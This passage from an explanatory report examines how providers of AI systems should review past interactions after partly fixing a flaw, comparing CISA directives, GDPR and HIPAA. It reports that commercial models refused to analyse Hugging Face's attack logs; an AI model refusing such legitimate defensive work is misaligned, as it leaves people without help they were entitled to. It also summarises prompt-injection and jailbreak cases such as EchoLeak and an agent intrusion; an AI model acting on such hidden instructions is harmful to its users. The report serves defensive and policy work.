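# Reviewing past interactions after a partial fix to a deployed AI system

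## What is an interim fix, and what is a look-back review?

Companies mostly run their public AI systems as online services and keep changing them after release, partly to repair flaws. For example, a user might find wording that gets a chat assistant to give instructions it should refuse, or a researcher might show that an email can make an office assistant hand over private files. The company then has to act, sometimes before its engineers understand the cause. An *interim mitigation*, also called a workaround or partial fix, reduces or blocks the known uses of a flaw while the cause remains. A *full fix* removes the cause.

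Both kinds of repair affect only future conversations, so anyone who has already used the flaw keeps what they got. A *look-back review* is a search of past interactions for signs that somebody used a newly known flaw before the company fixed it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did this kind of search on its own test records. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents.

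The *provider*, which runs the model and holds the service's own logs, is usually best placed to do such a search. A *deployer* offers or uses a product built on the model, as a bank does when it puts a customer-service assistant on its website. One company can be both provider and deployer.

### What a partial fix leaves in place

The vocabulary comes from software security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with newly found flaws, distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a vulnerability, from mitigation, which lessens its impact without removing it. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* describes the simplest mitigation as instructions for disabling the affected feature, and treats all such advice as at best a temporary solution. The glossary entry *mitigation* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is slightly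 wider, covering a temporary reduction in either the impact of a vulnerability or "the likelihood of its exploitation". This definition suits AI systems better, since many partial fixes to them make an attack harder to carry out but do little to reduce the damage if one succeeds.

Some plain examples show what remains after each measure:

- A filter on known prompts stops the wordings in the report and perhaps their close relatives. Somebody with a different wording may still get through.
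- Disabling a feature closes one path for as long as the feature stays off. Another feature may lead to the same place.
- Blocking a type of link can stop an assistant from sending data to an outside address by that route, but the assistant may still follow the hidden instructions that told it to try.
- Suspending an account stops one user, who may open another account. Everyone else can still use the flaw.

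*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures a developer can take into restrictions on users, limits on how often they can call the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. Companies already reserve the right to use several of these. Anthropic's usage policy allows it to warn users, or to throttle, suspend or terminate their access, when it suspects a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*. OpenAI may temporarily suspend a ChatGPT account after a request for child sexual abuse material. It may close the account permanently after repeated violations, but only after a separate review, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*.

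Even a restriction designed to be strict can have a gap. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts connections to external services and limits or disables features such as live web browsing. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point researchers found a way around it through a part of the application that the restrictions did not fully cover. OpenAI then patched that part on its servers.

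Such gaps are to be expected because a report tends to describe one path to a flaw when several exist. CERT/CC therefore advises developers to look for the other paths before they focus on the conditions in the original report. Language models present a further difficulty because the cause may lie in their basic design. Adir Gruss, co-founder of the security firm Aim, told Fortune that AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He thinks a lasting fix needs either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. If he is right, much of what companies announce as a fix for such a flaw is an interim mitigation in the sense used here, even if it works well against the reported case.

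### The life of a flaw

In the simplest order of events, a company releases a model or feature that contains a flaw. Someone uses the flaw for the first time, and someone reports it to the company, which puts a partial fix in place. The flaw then becomes public, and the company removes the cause. For software in general, CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* gives a shorter sequence in which people find a flaw, the vendor patches the code, and the patch then has to reach the systems that need it.

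EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through most of these stages. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, and in May it found further security issues around the same vulnerability. Aim waited until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw before publishing its research in June. These dates come from Aim, as reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The chronology includes no date for the flaw's first appearance and no use by an attacker, and Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected.

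The *exposure window* is the time during which somebody could have used the flaw, from its first appearance to an effective fix. CERT/CC lists "reducing days of risk" among the ways to reduce harm, and the exposure window includes all such days, even those before the company knew about the flaw. EchoLeak's exposure window was therefore at least five months, the time between its discovery and the full fix.

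Attackers can know about a flaw before anyone else in that early period. Schaffer, Mell and colleagues (2023) note in *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* that malicious actors look for unknown vulnerabilities, and that security experts sometimes learn of one only by finding evidence of an attack. They add that in many cases the owner of a system should tell users about the possible consequences of the flaw having existed, as well as about any patch they need to install.

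An interim mitigation closes the window only if it blocks every practical way of using the flaw. If Microsoft's April attempt had gone live and the company had searched its records only up to that day, the search would have missed the following weeks, when the issues that came to light in May may still have been open.

The scope of a look-back review also depends on how broadly the company defines the flaw. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. According to The Next Web, the security firm Varonis reported another data-theft flaw in the personal version of Copilot in August 2025, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis later showed that the same one-click technique worked against the enterprise search product, despite its additional guardrails. A reviewer who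 looks for any hidden instruction that made Copilot send data out has to search more widely and further back than one who looks only for the method in one report, and will probably find more.

Flaws can also become public before even a partial fix exists. On 29 October 2026, Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) described flaws that the firm Forever Security had found in five AI coding assistants. OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code still had no fix that day. Cursor had patched its own flaw on 1 October, three weeks after Forever's report. Anthropic and Microsoft had declined Forever's reports, pointing to a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project, and a company that does not accept that a flaw exists has no reason to start counting days.

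The window's end date depends partly on where the repair takes place. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. If a program runs on the user's machine, the window can stay open on each computer until somebody updates the program.

### Who abuses the flaw and who suffers

A look-back review can still achieve different things after a jailbreak, a prompt injection and a leak caused by a software bug, because the people involved are in different positions in each case.

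A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. The user is the abuser, and the people at risk are third parties who may never have used the service. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations. Such misuse need not involve a jailbreak, but it also puts third parties at risk from the user. After a jailbreak, a review can find the accounts that used it, so that the provider can act on them, and collect wordings that the first filter missed. It cannot take back text that a user has already copied, and it can lead to a warning for victims only if the conversations identify them.

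In a *prompt injection* attack, the user is the victim, because instructions hidden in content the model reads make it act against them. In EchoLeak the instructions were in an email, which the recipient did not have to open or click on, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from, Gruss told Fortune, so the user could not trace what had happened. Such a victim cannot report the theft, and may hear of it only if the company looks for it. The useful results of a review are therefore to notify the user and revoke any passwords, keys or access tokens the attacker may have obtained, rather than to suspend the account, which would punish the victim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking short-lived credentials while preserving the state of the session,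 so that the clean-up does not destroy the evidence.

A software bug can leak data without an attacker. For example, a storage error might show one customer the titles of another customer's chats. Reviewers then have to establish whose data went to whom, so that the company can notify the people affected and ask the recipients to delete what they received.

A real flaw can fall into more than one category. Check Point thought an attack through the gap in Lockdown Mode could start from a malicious prompt, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the last two cases, the attacker might be another customer, and the provider would then have one account to act on and a different customer to warn.

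A victim with good records can learn a lot about an attack afterward. After an autonomous agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, the company's team ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. They identified the affected credentials and extracted *indicators*, which are traces that suggest an attack, such as a phrase, an address or a pattern of actions. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the commercial models the team tried first refused to process the material because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with a model on its own machines. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, whereas a company that has just patched a reported flaw usually does not know whether anyone used it.

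A review can also improve the repair. O'Brien and his co-authors describe a hypothetical company that discovers large-scale misuse and immediately cuts the number of prompts customers can send per hour. This partial fix gives the company time to investigate. Over the next several months, it identifies the abusers and adds further restrictions and tracking before lifting the limit.

### The records a review can use

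In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what investigators need to explain an incident, including prompts, outputs, filter and tool records, timestamps, and anonymised user and session identifiers. For EchoLeak, they would want the email Copilot took in, the intermediate prompts, the agent's outputs and reasoning traces, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. A look-back review needs much the same material, but it must first find the incidents.

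| Record | What it can show about past use |
|---|---|
| Prompts and other content the model took in | The wording of a jailbreak, or the email or web page that carried hidden instructions |
| Outputs | Whether the model refused or complied, and whether private data appeared in the answer |
| Tool calls and their results | Which files an agent opened, what it sent, and which services it contacted |
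| Safety-classifier scores | How an automated filter rated the exchange at the time |
| Account data | Who sent a prompt, which accounts may belong together, and whom to notify |
| Network logs | Connections to outside addresses, sometimes even where the text of the conversation is gone |
| Change logs | When the flaw entered the system, and when each repair took effect |

No single row is enough. A low classifier score is weak evidence that an interaction was harmless if the flaw worked by getting past the classifier, as the EchoLeak attack did with Microsoft's classifiers against prompt injection. Prompts without outputs show what was attempted, but not whether it succeeded.

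An attacker may also have altered the records. The security firm NebuSec found a chain of flaws in Muse, Meta's personal assistant, that let an attacker read and change a user's stored conversations. A reviewer who relied on the conversation history in an affected account might be reading the attacker's version. *SoK* recommends storing logs outside the machine the agent runs on and making any changes to them detectable. Meta patched the Muse flaws before NebuSec published, and TechRadar reasoned in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that there would probably never be any abuse because the patch was on Meta's servers. That is a fair inference about the period after the patch, but somebody has to check the records for abuse before it. Those records may no longer exist, because providers delete many of them after a set period and don't store some customers' conversations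 at all.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs an assistant that handles 5 million conversations a day. An update introduces a flaw, and 40 days pass before the company learns of it and puts a partial fix in place. By then the assistant has handled 40 × 5 million = 200 million conversations, and someone might have used the flaw in any of them. The company doesn't know whether people used it many thousands of times or whether the only use was by the researcher who reported it.

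The figure of 200 million is provisional because it relies on the change log for the day the flaw appeared and assumes that the partial fix worked. If a second path stayed open, every further day adds 5 million conversations. The total is already about 1,400 times the number of test runs that Anthropic searched, and one person reading a conversation a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to read them all.

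## What does security practice ask for after a workaround?

Operators of ordinary computer systems face the same question when someone finds a flaw in a firewall or a mail server. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works to protect civilian federal agencies' networks, has answered it in binding orders. When attackers exploit a product those agencies use, CISA can issue an *emergency directive* that sets out what the agencies must do and by when. These directives do not cover military, intelligence or national security systems, and they do not bind private companies. According to AFCEA, a military communications association, CISA's Butera encouraged all organisations to treat the directives as best practice.

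A workaround protects a device against new attackers but not against one who is already inside. CISA's orders have addressed that possibility since at least 2021, at first case by case and, since June 2026, under a general rule.

### The emergency orders of 2021 to 2025

In April 2021 attackers were exploiting flaws in Pulse Connect Secure, a widely used product for reaching an office network from outside. The vendor did not yet have a patch for all of the flaws. A successful attacker could leave a *webshell* on the device, a small program that gives continuing access. CISA's *ED 21-03*, issued on 20 April, gave agencies three days to work through the following steps:

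1. Find every Pulse Connect Secure device, including any that another organisation hosts for the agency.
2. Run the vendor's integrity tool on each one. The tool checks the *hashes* of the device's files, short codes that change if anyone alters the file.
3. If everything matches, either run the tool again every 24 hours or apply the vendor's workaround, until a patch for all the flaws arrives.
4. If anything does not match, isolate the device but leave the power on, report an incident, and have the vendor help copy the memory and disk.

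Agencies had to run the tool even on fully updated devices because attackers could keep their access through upgrades. CISA's order therefore let the workaround replace the daily checks but not the initial one, however well the workaround performed. After a clean result, agencies could rely on the workaround alone, which is reasonable only if it keeps working.

Once the forensic analysis was complete, an agency that had found a mismatch also had to reset the device to its factory state, update it, look for unauthorised changes to its settings, and reset the passwords of all accounts that had passed through it. CISA told agencies to assume that an attacker had compromised all those accounts. An agency that skipped the search would have had no reason to change those passwords, and an intruder could have kept using them after the patch.

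CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-01 on Ivanti's Connect Secure and Policy Secure products on 19 January 2024. It issued supplemental directions on 31 January and 9 February, so agencies received three sets of instructions in three weeks. An organisation that considers its response finished after carrying out the first set can easily miss the later ones.

In 2025 another Ivanti flaw, listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-0282, affected the same two products and a third. A patch was available this time, but CISA still told agencies to start with *threat hunting*, a search for intruders who may not have set off any alarm. Agencies had to run Ivanti's integrity checker and then search every system that was connected to the device or had been recently, since an intruder could have moved to any of them.

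If the hunt found nothing, the agency had to factory-reset the device before installing the patch. It also had to monitor the login services that the flaw might have exposed and keep auditing privileged accounts. These precautions make sense if a clean result can be wrong. A reset removes much of what the hunt might have missed on the device, and monitoring gives the agency another chance to notice an intruder who has moved elsewhere.

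If the hunt found an intruder, the agency had to report to CISA and Ivanti, disconnect the device, and replace any exposed certificates, keys and passwords. For some accounts it had to reset the password twice and cancel the tokens that keep a user logged in. The device could return to service only after a full investigation and a patch.

CISA's *ED 25-03*, issued on 25 September 2025 about Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) firewalls, set the shortest deadline for collecting evidence. Attackers were using previously unknown flaws to run their own code on these devices, and had altered the read-only memory so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. By 11:59 p.m. the next day, agencies had to make a *core dump*, a copy of the working memory, from every internet-facing ASA hardware device, follow CISA's hunting instructions, and send the copy to CISA.

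If the result was "Compromise Detected", the agency had to disconnect the device without switching it off, report to CISA and work with it to evict the intruder. If the result was "No Compromise Detected", the agency had to update newer models by the same midnight deadline and permanently disconnect models whose support was about to end. Cisco assessed that the attackers had been able to alter the memory since at least 2024, so they might have controlled a device for a year or more before the order.

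CISA limited this search. Agencies could update virtual ASA devices, and Firepower devices running Cisco's Threat Defense software, without making a core dump first. The exemption for Firepower devices had a technical basis, since a start-up check on them would detect the altered memory. Later, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA ordered new steps to hunt for malware on Firepower and Secure Firewall products, including those that run Threat Defense. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that CISA had found malware called Line Viper and a backdoor called FIRESTARTER at a federal agency while investigating suspicious network connections. Cisco's patches had addressed the flaws, but a device that attackers had entered before the patch could remain at risk. The new steps therefore covered some devices that CISA had first let agencies update without a core dump.

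### The rule of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) made searching for intruders a standing duty for one class of flaws. It is a *binding operational directive*, which is compulsory like an emergency directive but sets general policy. It builds on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most flaws in the catalogue and six months to fix older ones, but did not require them to look for intruders.

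Under the new directive an agency has to answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each machine:

- **Asset exposure:** can outsiders reach the machine from the public internet?
- **KEV status:** is the flaw in the catalogue?
- **Exploit automation:** can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- **Technical impact:** does the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

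CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE ID, so the agency has to work out only the exposure of its own machines. The four answers can combine in 16 ways. Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, reproduces the deadline for each, and they reduce to five groups:

| Deadline | Flaws in this group | Forensic triage |
|---|---|---|
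| 3 days | In the catalogue and giving total control, if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated | Yes |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the catalogue with partial control or outside it with total control | No |
| 14 days | All other flaws in the catalogue; also flaws outside it on exposed machines, if the attack is automatable or gives total control, but not both | No |
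| 60 days | Outside the catalogue, and either exposed with neither automation nor total control, or automatable on a machine that is not exposed | No |
| Next major upgrade | Outside the catalogue, not exposed and not automatable | No |

*Forensic triage* is a quick examination to establish whether an attacker has compromised the system. Agencies must do it for three of the 16 combinations. CyberScoop's summary mentions triage only for flaws that meet all four criteria, which is the most severe of the three cases. Tenable's summary is too broad because it extends triage to every catalogued flaw that gives an attacker total control. In the table Netzer reproduces, such a flaw has a 14-day deadline and requires no triage if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated.

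Suppose an agency runs a public web server with a flaw that gives attackers total control and that they can exploit automatically. If the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue, the agency has three days to fix it but does not have to look for an intruder. If CISA then adds it to the catalogue, the deadline is still three days, but the agency must also look for an intruder. The server is just as vulnerable as before, but there is now evidence that someone has used the flaw. The duty applies even if there is no sign of an attack on the agency's own server.

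The duty to search covers few cases in practice. Tenable reports that in an initial analysis at one large civilian agency, CISA found that only 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day category, with or without triage, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. A regulator can more easily ask for searches when so few are required.

Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy* quotes CISA's reason for the search: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." Intruders can also arrive quickly. According to CISA, attackers entered a federal agency's network on 11 July 2024 through a flaw in GeoServer, a program running on one of its public servers, 11 days after the flaw became public. A patch on the fourteenth day would have come three days too late. The agency's security staff noticed the attack through alerts from their monitoring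 software, which a more careful intruder might not have set off.

The time limits run in calendar days from when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first, according to the newsletter ENKVA. CISA listed a flaw in Ivanti Sentry on Thursday 11 June and gave agencies until Sunday 14 June to repair it. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to begin meeting the directive's full set of timelines, but CISA has already started setting three-day deadlines for new catalogue entries.

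CISA's implementation guidance breaks the work down by hours since the listing. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, describes the sequence:

- **Within 2 hours:** decide whether the flaw requires triage, and if so, call in the response team, define how far the incident might extend, and set up a way of communicating that does not rely on systems an attacker may control.
- **From 2 to 24 hours:** save data that would vanish when a machine loses power, collect the rest of the required evidence, and then apply the critical patches available.
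- **From 6 to 24 hours:** begin to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder too early.
- **From 24 to 48 hours:** begin to analyse the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways of getting back in, and stolen data.
- **From 48 to 72 hours:** write a report with a timeline, the technical findings and recommended next steps.

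A team that follows this plan saves the evidence it needs to check for a break-in, patches the system before it knows whether one occurred, and finishes the analysis afterwards. This lets the team repair the system quickly and still search properly. CISA intends to update the guidance on a rolling basis, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

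Elastio doubts that a check at the time of the patch is enough. An attacker might have entered and left weeks earlier, and the evidence may be gone unless someone was recording throughout. Elastio sells a service that looks for signs of attack continuously, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The objection is still sound for evidence held only in memory, since a copy taken today won't show what was there last month. It is weaker where an organisation keeps long-term logs, because an investigator can search those later.

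The rule has a gap that matters more for partial fixes. Its deadlines depend on the facts, and Inside Privacy notes that a measure such as taking a system off the internet can change them. For example, a catalogued flaw that gives attackers total control, but that they cannot automate, calls for triage within three days on an exposed machine. Once the agency takes the machine off the internet, the table allows 14 days and requires no triage. Read literally, the table would let an interim mitigation remove the need for triage, even though an attacker may have got in before the machine was disconnected. A careful agency would assess the machine as it was while exposed.

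Repairs may also have to go ahead while the scale of past abuse is still unknown. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had ordered federal agencies to address flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. CISA knew that attackers had exploited the flaws, but the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

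### Why evidence comes before the fix

*So You Think You've Been Compromised…*, from the US government cybersecurity centre NCCIC, warns that any action on a computer changes its memory, files and logs, and that some of the most important evidence sits in places that a shutdown erases or that a system easily overwrites. Repairs are especially destructive. A restart clears the memory, where an intruder's program may have been running without ever being saved to disk. An upgrade can replace the files that an attacker altered. According to Carnegie Mellon University, rebuilding a computer destroys all the evidence on it. The university instructs staff to disconnect a compromised machine and run no further commands on it.

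This explains the instruction to disconnect a device but leave it on. Disconnecting it stops the intruder from sending commands or taking more data, and leaving it on preserves the contents of its memory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security likewise tells organisations not to shut down or restart a suspect system, or log out the current user.

Delay is also risky because the flaw stays open while investigators copy the evidence. Isolating the device removes most of that risk if the organisation can do without the device for a few hours. If it cannot, somebody has to decide how much further exposure to accept in order to preserve evidence. CISA did not always put evidence first. In 2021, it told agencies to upgrade any Pulse device running a version that the integrity tool did not support, and to run the tool afterwards. The upgrade might have destroyed some traces, but agencies could not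 have run the check without it.

### What changes when the provider owns the machine

Most of these instructions assume that an agency can run a tool on a device or disconnect it. A customer of a hosted AI model can do neither, and depends on the provider to fix the flaw and often to search for past exploitation. A customer that keeps its own copies of prompts and outputs can search those, but it cannot see whether someone exploited the same flaw through another customer's product.

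CISA has dealt with hosted systems mainly by requiring customers to ask their hosts. In 2021 agencies had to contact their hosting companies to ensure compliance. If a commercial host ran an affected version of the Pulse software, CISA required the agency to report an incident, even if nobody had seen an intruder. In its 2025 Cisco order, CISA told agencies to get status updates from their hosts. A status update may confirm only that the host has installed the patch, so a customer who wants to know what happened before then has to ask separately. The same is true of a bank that learns of a flaw in the model behind its customer-service assistant.

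FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, gives federal customers some help. FedRAMP (2026) responded to the June directive by making its new vulnerability rules mandatory for certified services from 7 December 2026. A service that still does not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose its certification. The rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect, because a provider must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't.

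The rules are more flexible about partial fixes. If a provider mitigates a flaw until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet, the provider does not need to fully remediate it. That is a sensible way to reduce future risk, but it does not show what happened before the mitigation. FedRAMP's notice covers exposure, exploitation, automation and impact but does not mention forensic triage. CISA has confirmed to FedRAMP that providers who follow the rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations for protecting federal information. An AI provider with a certified service could reasonably conclude from the notice that a good workaround is enough.

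A contract could require more. The directive does not apply directly to contractors unless their contract applies it, but it tells agencies to review their contracts for any changes needed. Inside Privacy expects that the directive's requirements may appear in future terms for contractors and cloud providers. An agency that buys an AI service could use that review to require the provider to search its records after a serious flaw and report the result. Private customers with enough bargaining power could do the same.

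CISA's main reason for the search applies only partly to AI systems. An intruder in a firewall may still be there after the patch, and the search is needed to get them out. A jailbreak usually leaves nothing in the model to remove. Prompt injection can give a provider much the same reason to search as an agency with a firewall, because its effects can outlast the repair. An agent that followed hidden instructions might have changed a file, created an account or handed over a password that still works. An assistant with a long-term memory might have stored the attacker's text and could act on it again after the repair.

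The advice about evidence also needs adapting. A new filter on a chat service does not normally erase stored conversations, so the provider can install it at once, but routine deletion does erase them. In the running example, the flaw had been open for 40 days when the company learned of it. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, it has already lost the first ten days, or 50 million conversations, and it loses another 5 million each day until it suspends deletion. It should also keep a copy of the old model, filters and settings, because investigators may need to test whether a suspicious prompt would have worked before the change. An agent in the middle of a task is more like a running computer, so the advice in *SoK* to preserve the state of its session applies.

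Searching conversations is harder than searching files. The Pulse tool could compare each file with a known original, and a mismatch was a clear reason to investigate, but no list of correct conversations exists. A strange prompt may come from an attacker, a novelist or a safety researcher, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary request. The federal timetable gives a team three days to examine a machine, so it is a poor guide to how long a company would need to review 200 million conversations.

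One of CISA's four questions is also poorly suited to jailbreaks. It measures technical impact by control of the machine, whereas the main harm from a jailbreak falls on people outside the service. A public chat service is exposed by definition, and a user can often send the same prompt automatically thousands of times, but the user does not normally gain total control of the provider's machine. If the flaw were in CISA's catalogue, the provider would therefore have three days to fix it and no duty to search, even if the model had told many people how to make a weapon. A provider adapting the rule would have to replace the question about technical impact with one about what the model could have revealed or done.

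A jailbreak without a CVE ID cannot enter the catalogue, and even a separate catalogue for AI flaws would work somewhat differently. When thousands of organisations run the same firewall, one victim's discovery can lead to a listing that prompts all the others to check their own systems. With a hosted model, the provider may have the only records that could reveal the first case. If it waits for evidence of abuse before searching them, that evidence may never appear.

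## When does a law require a look-back?

Incident laws mostly require a company to report what it knows, and few require it to investigate further. A company that has partly fixed a flaw often knows of no abuse, so a duty to report may not require it to do anything. A duty to check whether abuse occurred would apply at once, because a warning sign is enough to trigger it. CISA's triage rule imposes such a duty, but only on US federal agencies.

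None of the laws discussed below expressly requires an AI provider to search old conversations after partly fixing a jailbreak. Data-protection law comes closest, but only where personal data may have leaked. How close it comes to requiring a search depends on whether the law treats a company as knowing what it could have found with reasonable effort, and on who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete.

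### When a company is "aware" under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank that puts an assistant on its website is normally the controller, and the AI provider is its processor. A provider that offers a chat service to the public under its own name is the controller.

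Article 33 of the GDPR, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, gives the controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify its regulator. A controller that takes longer must explain the delay. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If a high risk is likely, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well.

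A breach in this sense is a security failure that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without authorization. A flaw that nobody has used is therefore not a breach, and neither is a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, unless the answer also reveals someone's personal data.

The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators agree on common guidance, regards a controller as aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, the controller may investigate for a short period, during which the 72 hours do not run. The Board does not specify how many days "short" means, but it expects the investigation to begin as soon as possible and allows a long one only in exceptional cases.

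In the Board's view, the controller has to act on any initial alert and establish whether a breach has occurred. If it fails to act in time and a breach later comes to light, the regulator may treat this as a failure to notify. The maximum fine for that is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator can also punish inadequate security as a separate violation.

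The GDPR therefore requires a controller to find out whether a breach has occurred, but it is less clear whether news of a flaw triggers that duty. The Board's examples mostly start with a sign that an incident has already happened. In one, a person receives a fake company email containing details of his real use of the service. In another, an outsider reports accidentally receiving a customer's data. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw by opening a stranger's chat gives the company a similar sign, and the demonstration may itself be a breach. If she used only her own test accounts, she has shown that a breach was possible, which the examples do not cover. The controller should probably still check, since under the GDPR it should have measures for establishing promptly whether a breach has taken place, and a known route to other people's data is a good reason to use them. A controller that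 refused could reply that the Board refers to potential breaches, and that it had been told only of a potential weakness.

A controller must sometimes report a breach even when evidence is missing. The Board gives the example of a lost USB key that holds unencrypted data. The controller may never learn whether anyone read the data, but it must report the loss because losing data is itself a breach. A flaw in an online service does not usually cause data loss, so if the logs are gone, the controller may be unable to be reasonably certain that a breach occurred.

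Deployers depend on their provider to tell them about a breach. A processor must notify the controller without undue delay once it is aware of one, and the Board adds that the processor need not assess the risk first. The controller in principle becomes aware when the processor tells it. A bank's 72 hours may therefore begin well after its provider first noticed something, and may never begin if the provider does not look. The GDPR requires the bank's contract with the provider to include help with breach duties, and the bank could use that clause to ask for a search.

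### The proposed change to the European rule

The European Commission wants to relax the rule as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus notification on higher-risk breaches (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council also supports 96 hours, and would require notification only if a breach is likely to result in a high risk to people (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026).

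According to the June note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), earlier drafts kept the 72-hour deadline because the higher threshold would leave mainly serious cases, in which regulators need early notice about highly sensitive data. The presidency extended the deadline to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification.

None of this is law yet. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* reported on 24 November 2026 that negotiations were still waiting for the Parliament to adopt a position. According to Lewis Silkin, EU leaders aim to finish the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

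The extra day would make little difference to a review that takes weeks, but the new threshold could matter a lot. At present, a controller that knows of a breach but cannot tell how serious it is, perhaps because its logs are incomplete, will usually have to report it, because it cannot show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, the same controller could decline to report, because it could not say that a high risk is likely. It would also have less reason to find out how large a leak was, since the answer could require it to report.

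### What US health-privacy law presumes

Ignorance is less of an excuse under US health-privacy law. The law applies to *covered entities*, such as hospitals and health insurers, and to their *business associates*, the firms that handle patient data for them. An AI provider that runs an assistant for a hospital can be a business associate. The law usually doesn't cover a general chat service where people choose to describe their symptoms.

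The text is in the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), part of the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations. Section 164.402 presumes a breach whenever someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses patient information in a way the privacy rules do not permit. There are a few exceptions, for example where an unauthorised recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. Otherwise, the hospital can avoid the presumption only by demonstrating a low probability of compromise. It has to consider at least four factors:

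- what information was involved, and how easily someone could identify the patient from it
- who used or received the information
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the hospital has reduced the risk to it

For the last factor, a credible assurance from the recipient that they have deleted their copy would help more than a partial fix. If the hospital decides not to notify, it has the burden under section 164.414 of proving that the event was not a breach.

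Under section 164.404, a company can be treated as having discovered a breach even if it didn't look for one. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that the hospital knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The knowledge of any employee or agent counts, except that of the person who committed the breach. The hospital must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 calendar days after discovery. If the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also tell prominent local media. Business associates have the same diligence test and the same 60-day limit for informing the hospital. Official commentary reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* allows a reasonable time to investigate, but the investigation has to fit within the 60 days.

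The presumption applies only once an impermissible access or disclosure has occurred. A bug that could have exposed patient records does not trigger it, however long the bug was there. The hospital then has to rely on the diligence rule to decide how thoroughly to look for an actual exposure.

### The same leak in Dublin and Ohio

Suppose an AI provider runs an assistant for two clinics, one in Dublin and one in Ohio. A bug sometimes shows one patient's conversation to another patient at the same clinic. As in the running example, the provider learns of the bug after 40 days and has already deleted the logs for the first ten.

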